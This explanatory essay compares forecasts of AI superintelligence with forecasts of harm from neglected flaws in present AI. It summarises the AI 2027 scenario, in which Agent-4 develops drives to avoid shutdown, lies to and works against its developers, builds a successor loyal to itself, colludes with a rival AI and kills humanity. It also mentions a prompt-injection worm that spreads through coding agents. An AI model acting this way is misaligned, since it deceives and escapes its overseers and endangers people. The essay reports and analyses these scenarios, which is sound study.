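# Forecasts of superintelligence and forecasts of near-term harm from AI: how their assumptions differ

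## What the two kinds of forecast predict

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need a human mind, such as writing, programming or reading X-rays. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and it does not exist yet. A superintelligence forecast predicts an outcome that depends on somebody building superintelligence. That outcome may be bad, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, or good, such as a civilisation whose members use these machines to outgrow the limits of the human body and mind.

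A neglect forecast does not depend on superintelligence. It predicts that AI at or near its present ability will cause harm because people miss a fault or fail to act on it. The term therefore covers both blindness, which is not seeing the fault, and neglect in the strict sense, which is not acting on a fault that one sees or could see.

Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made a superintelligence forecast in September 2026. He wrote that the risk of AI killing everybody within ten years was more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Hubinger was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives by pursuing superintelligence. The experts CBS News consulted thought the basic threat was that AI systems become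 harder to control as they grow more capable.

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, gave a warning in February 2026 that is an example of a neglect forecast. Sample (2026) reported in *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'* that Wooldridge thinks commercial pressure drives companies to release AI products before anyone fully understands what they can do and where they fail. The result could be a disaster like the burning of the Hindenburg, the German airship whose loss in 1937 destroyed public confidence in airship travel. The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026) quotes Wooldridge calling such a moment "very plausible", a phrase that gives no probability or date.

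In January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison predicted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs on a user's computer, would have their "Challenger disaster" within a year. The name refers to the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. In the worst case, somebody plants text that an agent reads and obeys, and the text then copies itself into software that other people install. Willison admits to giving agents almost unlimited permissions, and each time nothing goes wrong, the practice feels a little safer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this habit the normalization of deviance. As Willison (2025) explained it, organisations that get away with ignoring safety rules build the unsafe attitude into their culture. Willison is therefore describing the neglect of safety, whereas Wooldridge mostly describes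 a failure to see the danger.

Both kinds of warning can identify the same cause, a commercial race between companies. On the day of the Guardian's story, Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reported a top researcher's view that this race could risk human extinction. Wooldridge also blamed a commercial race, but he expected it to cause a disaster that people would survive and learn to fear.

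### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Writers usually sort such warnings into near-term and long-term. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers use these labels to draw four different distinctions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. A single author could define near-term issues by their date and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Certainty concerns the evidence for a forecast rather than its content, which is when the harm will come, how large it will be, and whether it will come from the AI's superiority or from human failure.

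Confusing these questions has weakened arguments in actual debates. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who rejected the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten human existence. Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never relied on superintelligence being imminent. Etzioni had used evidence about timing to dispute a claim about the size and cause of the threat.

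A more recent example is the table of risks in *Humanity in the Age of AI* by El Louadi (2025), a critic of extinction warnings. It lists job losses and biased systems as "immediate" and documented, and superintelligence with the wrong goals as hypothetical and "5-10+ years" away. The table thus sorts risks into two groups that differ in timing, evidence and cause all at once. But a harm can also be speculative and near, or well documented and slow to reach its worst, and the table has no row for either.

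Writers also use words for the scale of harm inconsistently. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) shows writers on both sides of the debate using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they meant the same thing, and proposes keeping "existential risk" for the risk of human extinction. That definition is clear, but it excludes another outcome many superintelligence forecasters fear, in which people could survive but permanently lose control.

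The labels "near-term" and "long-term" also no longer match the forecast dates. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks superintelligence could emerge within 1 to 10 years, according to CBS News. Ten years is hardly long-term by the standards of pension policy, for example. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the arrival of very capable AI before 2030 as plausible enough to plan for. Others disagree, including Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who told CBS News that it would take years, if not decades, for AI to match human skills across the board.

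Some harms from present systems could take longer than that to unfold. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms spread might make inequality irreversible. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp describe how human rights violations could erode democracy, weakened democracies could fail to cooperate, and societies could then be unable to deal with threats to their existence. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as AI with the wrong goals. The comparison is hard to check because they give no probabilities for the steps and distrust such numbers on principle. Their argument does show that a forecast about neglected present harms can end in catastrophe. Some writers distinguish a decisive pathway, in which one overwhelming event causes catastrophe,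 from an accumulative pathway, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses.

| Forecast | When | How large | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, in CBS News | Within a decade | Death of all humans | AI that people cannot control |
| Wooldridge, in The Guardian | No date | A disaster that shatters confidence in AI | Release before adequate testing |
| Willison | Within a year | At worst, malicious code spreading between programmers' computers | Users who have grown used to unsafe practice |
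| Müller and Spielkamp | No date, gradual | Possible collapse of civilisation | Rights violations and failing institutions |

A date also means little without a definition of what is supposed to arrive, since two people who name the same year may have different systems in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, but definitions vary. Google DeepMind researchers use "Exceptional AGI" for a system that equals or beats 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. CBS News defines superintelligence in the words of a petition to halt its development, as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Müller and Spielkamp require only that it exceed humans across most domains.

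### The first texts

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the central argument behind forecasts of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. The result would be an intelligence explosion, which is rapid growth in AI ability that follows when AI does the research that improves AI. Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Good held that human survival depends on building one early, and acknowledged the danger only in a proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

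According to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Alan Turing expected in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control, before Good had the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1959.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, disagreed with Good over the proviso about docility. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He listed three routes besides AI: large networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

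Vinge doubted that anybody could keep such a mind confined. He compared it to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that also happened to set them free. Vinge thought human extinction was possible, and perhaps not the most frightening outcome. He also allowed that progress could level off and the runaway never start, if designers could not cope with the complexity of ever better hardware.

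Researchers have since divided Good's loop into parts that they try to measure. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work, so an uplift of two in programming means that programmers finish in half the time. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. If a system succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person four hours, its 50% time horizon is four hours. Takeoff is the period between AI automating its own research and superintelligence. Under Good's argument, it could last weeks or decades.

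The other line goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, pointed out that a machine can escape human control without exceeding human intelligence if it acts so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it has finished, when their criticism is useless. His plainest example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is not intelligent, but the owner's instruction leaves out part of what he wants, and he discovers the mistake too late.

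However, Wiener belongs only partly to the neglect line. In the same article, he describes draughts-playing programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and warns that as machines improve, they come closer to dominating people.

Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. He recalled people's reactions in the introduction to *Computer Power and Human Reason*, reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976). Some psychiatrists proposed using such a system to treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Others believed that ELIZA had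 solved the general problem of making computers understand language, although his own paper had tried to say that no general solution was possible. These reactions are anecdotes, with no count of how many users responded this way. Weizenbaum concluded from them that public decisions about a technology depend more on what people believe it can do than on what it can do. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum's work, uses a later name, the ELIZA effect, for people's tendency to credit computer systems with more understanding than they have. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is different because it does not require a belief that the machine understands anything.

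Weizenbaum also made a moral claim that no measurement of accuracy could settle. *The Limits of Computation* quotes him conceding that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions, sometimes even correct ones, but insisting that they ought not be given such tasks. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis by Ronni Rosenberg (1980) that Weizenbaum supervised, made the worry more practical by linking the difficulty of understanding large systems to the need to trust them.

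### Forecasts, scenarios and conditional forecasts

A full forecast gives the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. Hubinger's warning nearly does this, and anyone can check it in ten years. Researchers collect such probabilities from AI specialists and from superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts.

*AI 2027* is a scenario, a connected story about how events might go. Scenarios are useful because they make people think through causes and consequences in order. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen in full, so one wrong detail does not show that the general expectation was wrong.

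A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event on the assumption that something else happens first. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI, told CBS News that if the world allows a completely unfettered race to build superintelligent robots, the chance of losing control in the next few decades is "way above 50%". Without the condition, this would be a different and much gloomier prediction. If governments stop the race, nobody will ever be able to check whether the forecast was accurate.

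Some invented numbers show how much the condition can matter. Suppose Anna puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 60% if nobody slows AI development, and at 5% if somebody does. She thinks it only 20% likely that nobody will. Her overall probability is then

0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16,

or 16%. Ben, who expects business as usual, says 16% as well. A newspaper that prints Anna's 60% beside Ben's 16% will report a deep disagreement, when she has given no overall figure that differs from his. If Anna came to think it 90% likely that nobody would slow development, her overall figure would rise to about 55%, though her view of the technology had not changed at all.

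Even the matching 16% proves little, because Ben's forecast is also conditional. "Business as usual" might mean that companies go on racing, which is close to Anna's "no slowdown". It could equally mean that society handles AI as it has handled other technologies, with cautious buyers, lawsuits and regulation after accidents. *AI as Normal Technology* relies on slow diffusion, where diffusion means the spread of a technology into actual use rather than its invention. Someone who expects slow diffusion already counts considerable delay as "usual". To compare the two forecasts, Anna and Ben would each have to give a probability under the other's condition. They might then find that they agree about the technology but disagree about whether governments will act. That would be their crux, a question whose answer would bring two disagreeing people closer together.

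The two kinds of forecast can both be right. Laboratories could continue to advance towards superintelligence while hospitals, courts and armies misuse the systems they already have, so one person can consistently give both outcomes a high probability.

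## What a forecast of superintelligence has to assume

Good argued in 1965 that one clever machine would lead to an intelligence explosion. A forecast that ends in human extinction or a permanent loss of control has to assume more. AI ability has to keep growing until AI can do AI research. That research has to speed up further research by more than diminishing returns slow it down. The resulting systems have to gain enough power to overrule everyone else, and they, or the people who own them, have to pursue goals that would be disastrous for the rest of humanity. Finally, everyone who could stop the process has to fail to do so in time.

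*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turns these assumptions into a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its successive models, Agent-0 to Agent-5. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The authors chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely year for AGI, though their medians (the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not) were somewhat later. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland defended the detail as a way to give people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any one of them is unlikely.

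### Ability keeps growing

For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in algorithms, test scores and the computing power used to train and run AI. It also uses measurements by the AI evaluation organisation METR. The length of coding task that AI could complete had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. If the doublings kept getting faster, by March 2027 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person years. AI 2027 says this might be enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of an AI company's best programmer faster and more cheaply, but it describes the length of task required as very uncertain.

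The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the concept of intelligence that such extrapolations rely on. In September 2026 he declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate and wrote an open letter instead. The letter's first argument is that forecasters of doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. Pinker sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

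Alexander replied that different abilities in AI do rise together. He cited Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. He also recalled that in 2022, when GPT-3 failed at simple sums about trophies on a table, Pinker guessed that larger models would still fail in such ways. GPT-4 could do the sums, and an OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the open letter, Pinker admits he underestimated how capable language models would become.

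Alexander has the better argument in this exchange on whether AI ability can be measured and extrapolated. That does not mean the trend will continue, and Alexander himself expects it to flatten eventually, but he argues that nobody has a good reason to put the ceiling just below human level. Pinker's remark about experiments raises a separate problem that correlated test scores do not resolve. However clever an AI researcher is, it often has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and this limits the speed of an intelligence explosion even in *AI 2027*.

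### AI research speeds itself up

The story tracks that speed with a "progress multiplier", a form of uplift that covers all research on algorithms, including the time experiments take.

| Date in *AI 2027* | Stage of automation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 assists human researchers | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Every researcher manages a team of AIs | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 |
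| June 2027 | Most humans at the company can no longer help | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder. AI 2027 bases these dates on estimates of how long each advance would take human researchers working alone, shortened according to how much AI would help. It says the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

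A small model shows what it takes for such a process to run away. Let C be all the research work done so far, and A the ability of AI. Suppose that AI does the research, so C grows at the rate A, and that ability depends on accumulated research as A = C^r. The exponent r measures how well research pays, since doubling the total amount of research multiplies ability by 2^r. Together these give

dC/dt = C^r.

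Starting from C = 1, the solution is

C(t) = [1 + (1 − r)t]^(1/(1 − r)) if r is not 1, and C(t) = e^t if r = 1.

Each doubling of C takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.5, each takes about 1.41 times as long, so C keeps growing but its growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. If r is 1.5, each takes only about 71% as long as the last, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time.

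No real technology becomes infinitely good, so r would have to fall at some point. In the paper's example, human researchers halve the cost of training a certain model every year, and AI then makes research 100 times faster. The cost now halves every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before research reaches its limits. The world gets five to ten years of progress in 18 to 37 days. The forecast depends on how far AI gets before research reaches those limits.

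The model also leaves out experiments, which need chips as well as ideas. Suppose that doubling AI's ability multiplies the pace of research by only 2^α, where α is less than 1, because experiments have to wait for compute. Then dC/dt = C^(αr), and growth runs away only if αr is above 1. If α is one half, r has to exceed 2. *AI 2027* includes such a bottleneck. In September 2027 of its scenario, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking about 50 times faster than humans, but they make algorithmic progress only about 50 times faster.

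In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, that a process with several necessary parts can go no faster than its slowest part, and that growth will run into physical limits. Thorstad also notes that huge increases in computing power have produced much smaller gains in performance at tasks such as chess. Thorstad considers sustained, accelerating growth an extraordinary claim and thinks its defenders have not offered nearly enough evidence for it.

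These are good reasons to expect r to be lower than enthusiasts assume, and to fall over time, but they do not show that it is below 1. One of Thorstad's examples comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But over those four decades or so, the number of transistors doubled about 20 times, while an 18-fold increase in researchers is only a little over four doublings. In the model above, that makes r almost 5, well above the threshold of 1, even though ideas became much harder to find.

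Thorstad could fairly answer that transistor counts don't measure intelligence. If a million times more computing power makes a program only a few times better at research, then r is small when A measures research ability, which is the measure the feedback depends on. Much of this dispute is therefore about the value of r for research ability, which nobody can infer from the history of chips.

Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than most superintelligence forecasts need. An AI could be much better than the best humans without being orders of magnitude more intelligent, and it could reach that level through decades of ordinary progress. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher whose risk estimate is discussed below, puts relatively little weight on rapid self-improvement, but *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, treats it as the core of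 the danger. Slower progress does make another assumption harder to defend, because it gives people more time to step in.

### What the systems want and how they get their way

The next assumption is that developers fail at alignment, which means getting an AI to have the goals they intend. OpenBrain writes a document of rules and principles and trains its models to follow it, but nobody can look inside a model to check whether the training worked. Most of Agent-4's training rewards success at difficult tasks, and a small part rewards honesty. Outside a few areas with checkable answers, though, statements that only look honest are rewarded as well as honest ones. Agent-4 ends up with a mix of drives to finish tasks, advance AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It comes to see the rules as a nuisance, much as a chief executive who only wants a profit sees regulations.

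The authors call this a guess and say that researchers have no consensus on what goals such systems would have. They say their story would be more hopeful if the AIs that automate research still reason in English that people can read, because humans would then notice bad goals far more easily.

Pinker objects that doomsday scenarios, such as the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. IT之家 adds in an editorial note that the paperclip scenario also assumes a system with one all-consuming goal. Both objections apply less to Agent-4, which has many goals and no particular wish to dominate anyone. In the story, training keeps rewarding Agent-4 for gathering resources and information because these help with nearly every task, and the habit persists after the tasks end. But Pinker is right that intelligence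 alone does not produce such drives. If training doesn't produce them either, the misaligned branch of the forecast fails at this step, however capable the systems become.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in the academic literature on existential risk from AI. They searched two scholarly databases and narrowed 233 entries to 81 peer-reviewed papers. They found that many of the papers made bold claims with little support. Some defined dangerous AI by its inner life. One assumed that AI would develop motivations once it became aware of its own mortality, and another used the arrival of machine self-consciousness to divide the near future from the far future. The reviewers found much less about infrastructure, politics and the power of large technology companies, although any such future would depend on all three.

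This criticism is damaging to those 81 papers, but less so to the chain as a whole. The reviewers searched in September 2024, before *AI 2027* came out, and left out blogs, books and reports, where they acknowledge most of this debate happens. The chain doesn't require a conscious machine, only one that plans well and has the wrong goals. *AI 2027* also covers chips, electricity, spending and the rivalry between China and the United States in detail. The complaint does apply to its treatment of institutions, because courts, voters, regulators and other companies mostly react to OpenBrain and seldom change what it does.

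The story's two endings begin in October 2027, after a leak reveals signs that Agent-4 is working against its developers. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using it. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4, and over the next two years people hand Agent-5 nearly everything it needs. Officials almost always accept its advice, and the army puts it into weapons because China is doing the same. The American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a peace treaty that is secretly a bargain between themselves. In mid-2030, with robot factories covering much of the planet, the two AIs' joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons because humans have become an obstacle.

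In AI 2027, Agent-5 gains most of its power by being useful. People dismiss warnings about it because earlier warnings about AI were not followed by disasters. Forecasts of harm from neglect also assume that people will dismiss warnings, but in this scenario doing so leads to harm only because the AI is superhuman.

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies, shut it down and build less capable models whose reasoning people can read. These lead to an aligned superintelligence in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending. Some committee members fantasise about taking over the world by giving the AIs secret instructions to be loyal to them. Nobody does it, partly because the AIs' readable reasoning would expose the plot. Even so, a committee of at most 20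 people ends up in charge of the most powerful technology in history. The review on MIRI's website found only the race ending realistic and said that the slowdown ending relied on "wildly optimistic miracles".

### Somebody stops it

Neither ending was meant as advice. AI Futures Project published its recommendation on 9 July 2026 in a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the US and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

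In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo set out four principles, each of which addresses a different step in the forecast. The first is to buy time by banning intelligence explosions, so that AI research continues without each advance speeding up the next. The second is complete openness about research, which lets outsiders check which goals a company is training into its models. The third is to spread AI widely, which keeps any one company or government from gaining decisive power. The last is to make the progress reversible. If the deal collapses, the two countries destroy the data centres built since it began, so that a new race would not start with far more compute than the old one had.

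The plan does not require the two governments to trust each other. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander explains that few companies can design or make advanced chips, and that large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could therefore find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to sites that both countries monitor. In the scenario, development pauses in the mid-2030s at AIs about as able as the best human experts. These AIs work on alignment while guards, restricted networks and rival AIs contain them. The plan puts alignment first because this containment would fail against a superintelligence.

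A pause in AI development cannot last forever, because arms treaties tend to break down and better chips will eventually let small groups train dangerous systems. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might reach its own intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade.

Plan A depends heavily on political will. Alexander admits that America makes only good decisions in it because the writers chose that, although they tried to make China's behavior believable. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China among the obstacles. Kokotajlo's team gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Since the plan removes the race, the secrecy and the intelligence explosion, that remaining risk is a measure of how much Kokotajlo worries about alignment itself.

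### From a chain to a probability

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) broke a similar argument into six steps, with a deadline of 2070, and gave each step a probability assuming the earlier ones had come true. The last column of the table gives the total risk if only that step's probability is changed to 90%, which is an increase for every step except the last.

| Step | Carlsmith's figure | Total with this step at 90% |
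|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 7.1% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 5.8% |
| Building safe versions is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 11.6% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.1% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 11.6% |
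| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.9% |

Multiplying the middle column gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. With every step at 90%, the product is 0.9^6, which is about 53%. Someone who finds each step very likely thus ends up with ten times the risk, and still only slightly better than even odds of catastrophe.

Much smaller changes also matter. Raising both 65% figures to 75%, the 80% to 92% and both 40% figures to 46% takes the overall estimate past 10%. Few people could justify choosing 40% over 46% on a question like this, and Carlsmith warned that the figures were subjective probabilities for imprecisely defined claims. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, records that he raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later.

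Pinker complained about such chains of assumptions long before the exchange with Alexander. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused people who fear AI of adding "one dubious assumption after another". Multiplying the assumptions' probabilities accounts for that complaint, because every extra assumption lowers the final probability. Some of Carlsmith's readers thought this method made the final probability too low.

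Multiplying probabilities along a chain of claims can underestimate the risk of catastrophe, partly because the chain describes only one route to it. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, called the 5% estimate a lower bound because catastrophe could also happen in ways that violate one of the six claims. People also find it hard to imagine the earlier steps as already true. Someone who now thinks it very unlikely that AI could disempower humanity should think it much more likely in a world where power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. A forecaster who forgets to make that adjustment at each step will multiply several numbers that are all too low.

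In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, written before he worked on *AI 2027*, Lifland objected to how the steps in Carlsmith's report were framed. He argued that Carlsmith should have asked how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it might avoid a catastrophe. If reaching safety takes six achievements, each 90% likely given the ones before, the chance of safety is 53% and the chance of failure is 47%. Multiplying probabilities makes the future look dangerous here because the steps are conditions for the good outcome.

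Carlsmith accepted that dividing claims into parts had a problem, but did not think forecasters should stop doing it. In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he wrote that a forecaster who gives one overall number can easily overlook how many things have to be true at once. He added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, and in a positive as well as a negative form. How to divide the argument is partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates it with a separate condition that some systems know what they are and whether they are still in training. If different divisions produce very different estimates, the forecaster learns that the answer depends heavily on the method. The 5% is best read as a record of which steps Carlsmith doubted most, namely the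 difficulty of alignment and the growth of local damage into a worldwide loss of power.

### The good outcomes need extra assumptions too

Hopeful forecasts of superintelligence share the early assumptions. They have to assume that AI will become superhuman, and most have to assume that this will happen quickly. They must then assume that somebody will solve alignment, that whoever controls the systems will share the benefits, and that people would want to live in the resulting world.

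In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated exponential improvement in computing and related technologies to a "singularity" in 2045, by which time most intelligence would be non-biological. He expected people to merge with their machines, which avoids part of the problem because conflict between humans and a superintelligence looks less likely if humans are part of it. But merging requires connections between brains and computers that work safely and improve as fast as AI does. If superintelligence arrived well before those connections, it would face unimproved humans, as in *AI 2027*. Kurzweil also has to assume that the merged beings would keep what people value about being human, which he can't infer from trends in computing.

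Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a thought experiment rather than a forecast, starts where such forecasts end. Bostrom supposes that humanity has solved its technical and political problems and that machines do everything better than people can, then asks what would give a life purpose. The book shows that abundance and safety would not guarantee a good outcome. *AI 2027* refers readers to it in a note on the slowdown ending, in which many people live contentedly on a basic income while a tiny circle controls the AIs.

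Seth Baum and colleagues sorted possible futures into four classes in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019). In status quo trajectories, civilisation stays broadly as it is. In catastrophe trajectories, one or more events seriously harm it. In technological transformation trajectories, technology puts it on a fundamentally different course, and in astronomical trajectories it spreads beyond Earth. A hopeful superintelligence forecast usually predicts a transformation and then expansion into space, and each step needs its own assumptions. Besides intelligence, settling other planets requires somebody to build the rockets and find the energy, and the people concerned to agree on who may claim what.

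The classes also depend on who counts as part of the civilisation. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people settle the solar system, while in the race ending the AIs spread through it, with great success by their own standards, and keep scans of human brains in storage.

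## What a forecast of harm through blindness or neglect has to assume

A neglect forecast doesn't need an intelligence explosion, but it depends on up to four other assumptions. The first is that organisations will use AI before it is reliable enough for the job. The second is that the people who check its work will miss some of its errors. The third is that those who could fix a known fault will lack a good reason to do so. The fourth is that harm will build up faster than anyone repairs it. A forecast of many wrongly refused loans needs little more than the first two assumptions, while a forecast of the collapse of civilisation needs all four, and the fourth has to stay true for a long time.

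An opinion piece from 2026, Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, comes close to a pure forecast of this kind. Its author expects companies to dismiss workers long before AI can replace them, because executives who have seen a good demonstration mistake fluent language for dependable work. He worries most about half-capable systems with narrow goals and access to critical infrastructure. Early dismissals would also make mistakes harder to catch, since the people who used to do a job are often the ones who would notice a machine doing it badly. Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who are otherwise sceptical of AI catastrophe, call the underlying problem the "capability-reliability gap", and they set out to measure it in a February 2026 paper with Stephan Rabanser.

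A fault everybody knows about can last for years if the people who would pay to fix it are not the people it hurts. Suppose a hospital's AI makes scheduling errors that cost patients £5 million a year and the hospital £500,000 in complaints, and that fixing it would cost the hospital £2 million a year. The repair would leave patients and the hospital £3.5 million a year better off in total, but the hospital itself would lose £1.5 million, so it leaves the fault in place. Competition makes this worse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies with strict human oversight will lose ground to companies that hand decisions to AI. It adds that companies employing people face minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes, while AI systems have few equivalent costs.

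### How many errors get through

A simple formula connects the first two assumptions:

uncaught errors = uses × error rate × (1 − share caught).

Suppose that AI makes ten million decisions a year about benefit claims, that 1% are wrong and that human reviewers catch 90% of the wrong ones. The number that get through is

10,000,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.90) = 10,000.

Now the supplier halves the error rate. Reviewers see fewer mistakes, begin to trust the system and catch only 70% of the errors that remain:

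10,000,000 × 0.005 × (1 − 0.70) = 15,000.

The AI's error rate halves, but its mistakes harm 50% more people. Halving the error rate reduces harm only if the share of errors that reviewers miss less than doubles. Here, harm would have fallen only if reviewers had kept catching more than 80% of errors.

| Case | Decisions a year | Wrong | Caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 1% | 90% | 10,000 |
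| Better AI, same checking | 10 million | 0.5% | 90% | 5,000 |
| Better AI, laxer checking | 10 million | 0.5% | 70% | 15,000 |
| Better AI, slightly laxer checking, twice the use | 20 million | 0.5% | 80% | 20,000 |

None of these cases requires a leap in ability. The forecast can be right even if the system improves every year, as long as use grows or checking declines enough to cancel the improvement. That condition depends on how people respond, which a list of the AI's mistakes can't show. Automation bias makes a decline in checking plausible, but only experiments on real reviewers can show how large that decline is.

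The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) gives an example that includes their cost. If an AI gives wrong medical advice 1% of the time, and each wrong answer costs an average of $500,000 in liability, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. This calculation leaves out checking. If a doctor caught 90% of the wrong advice before it reached the patient, the expected cost would fall to $500.

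Adding a second reviewer helps little if both reviewers rely on the same misleading summary. If each catches 90% of errors and they work independently, only 1,000 of 100,000 wrong decisions get past both. When they share that summary, the second catches very little that the first missed, and close to 10,000 get through.

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained why safeguards fail together in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve there stuck open, but a light in the control room made it appear shut, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Perrow thought such accidents were "normal" in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and are so tightly coupled that one failure sets off the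 next before anyone can step in. An extra safety device can make such a system more dangerous by adding another way for its parts to interact.

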